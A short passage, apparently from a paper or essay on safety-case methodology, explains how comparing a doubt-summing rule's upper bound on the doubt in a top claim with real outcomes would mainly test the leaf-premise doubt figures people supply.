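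A study that compared the rule's results with actual outcomes would mostly test the figures that people put in. If the doubts add up to 5% in each of 100 safety cases, we should expect at most five false top claims. Fifteen would be strong evidence that the leaf doubts were too low or that the arguments lacked premises, but it wouldn't refute the rule, which is a theorem. The rule sets only an upper limit on doubt in the top claim, so it would also be consistent with all 100 top claims being true. Researchers could learn more by checking the leaf premises as well. They could count the false premises to see whether the doubts were accurate, and count the safe systems with false premises to see how much the rule overstates the risk.
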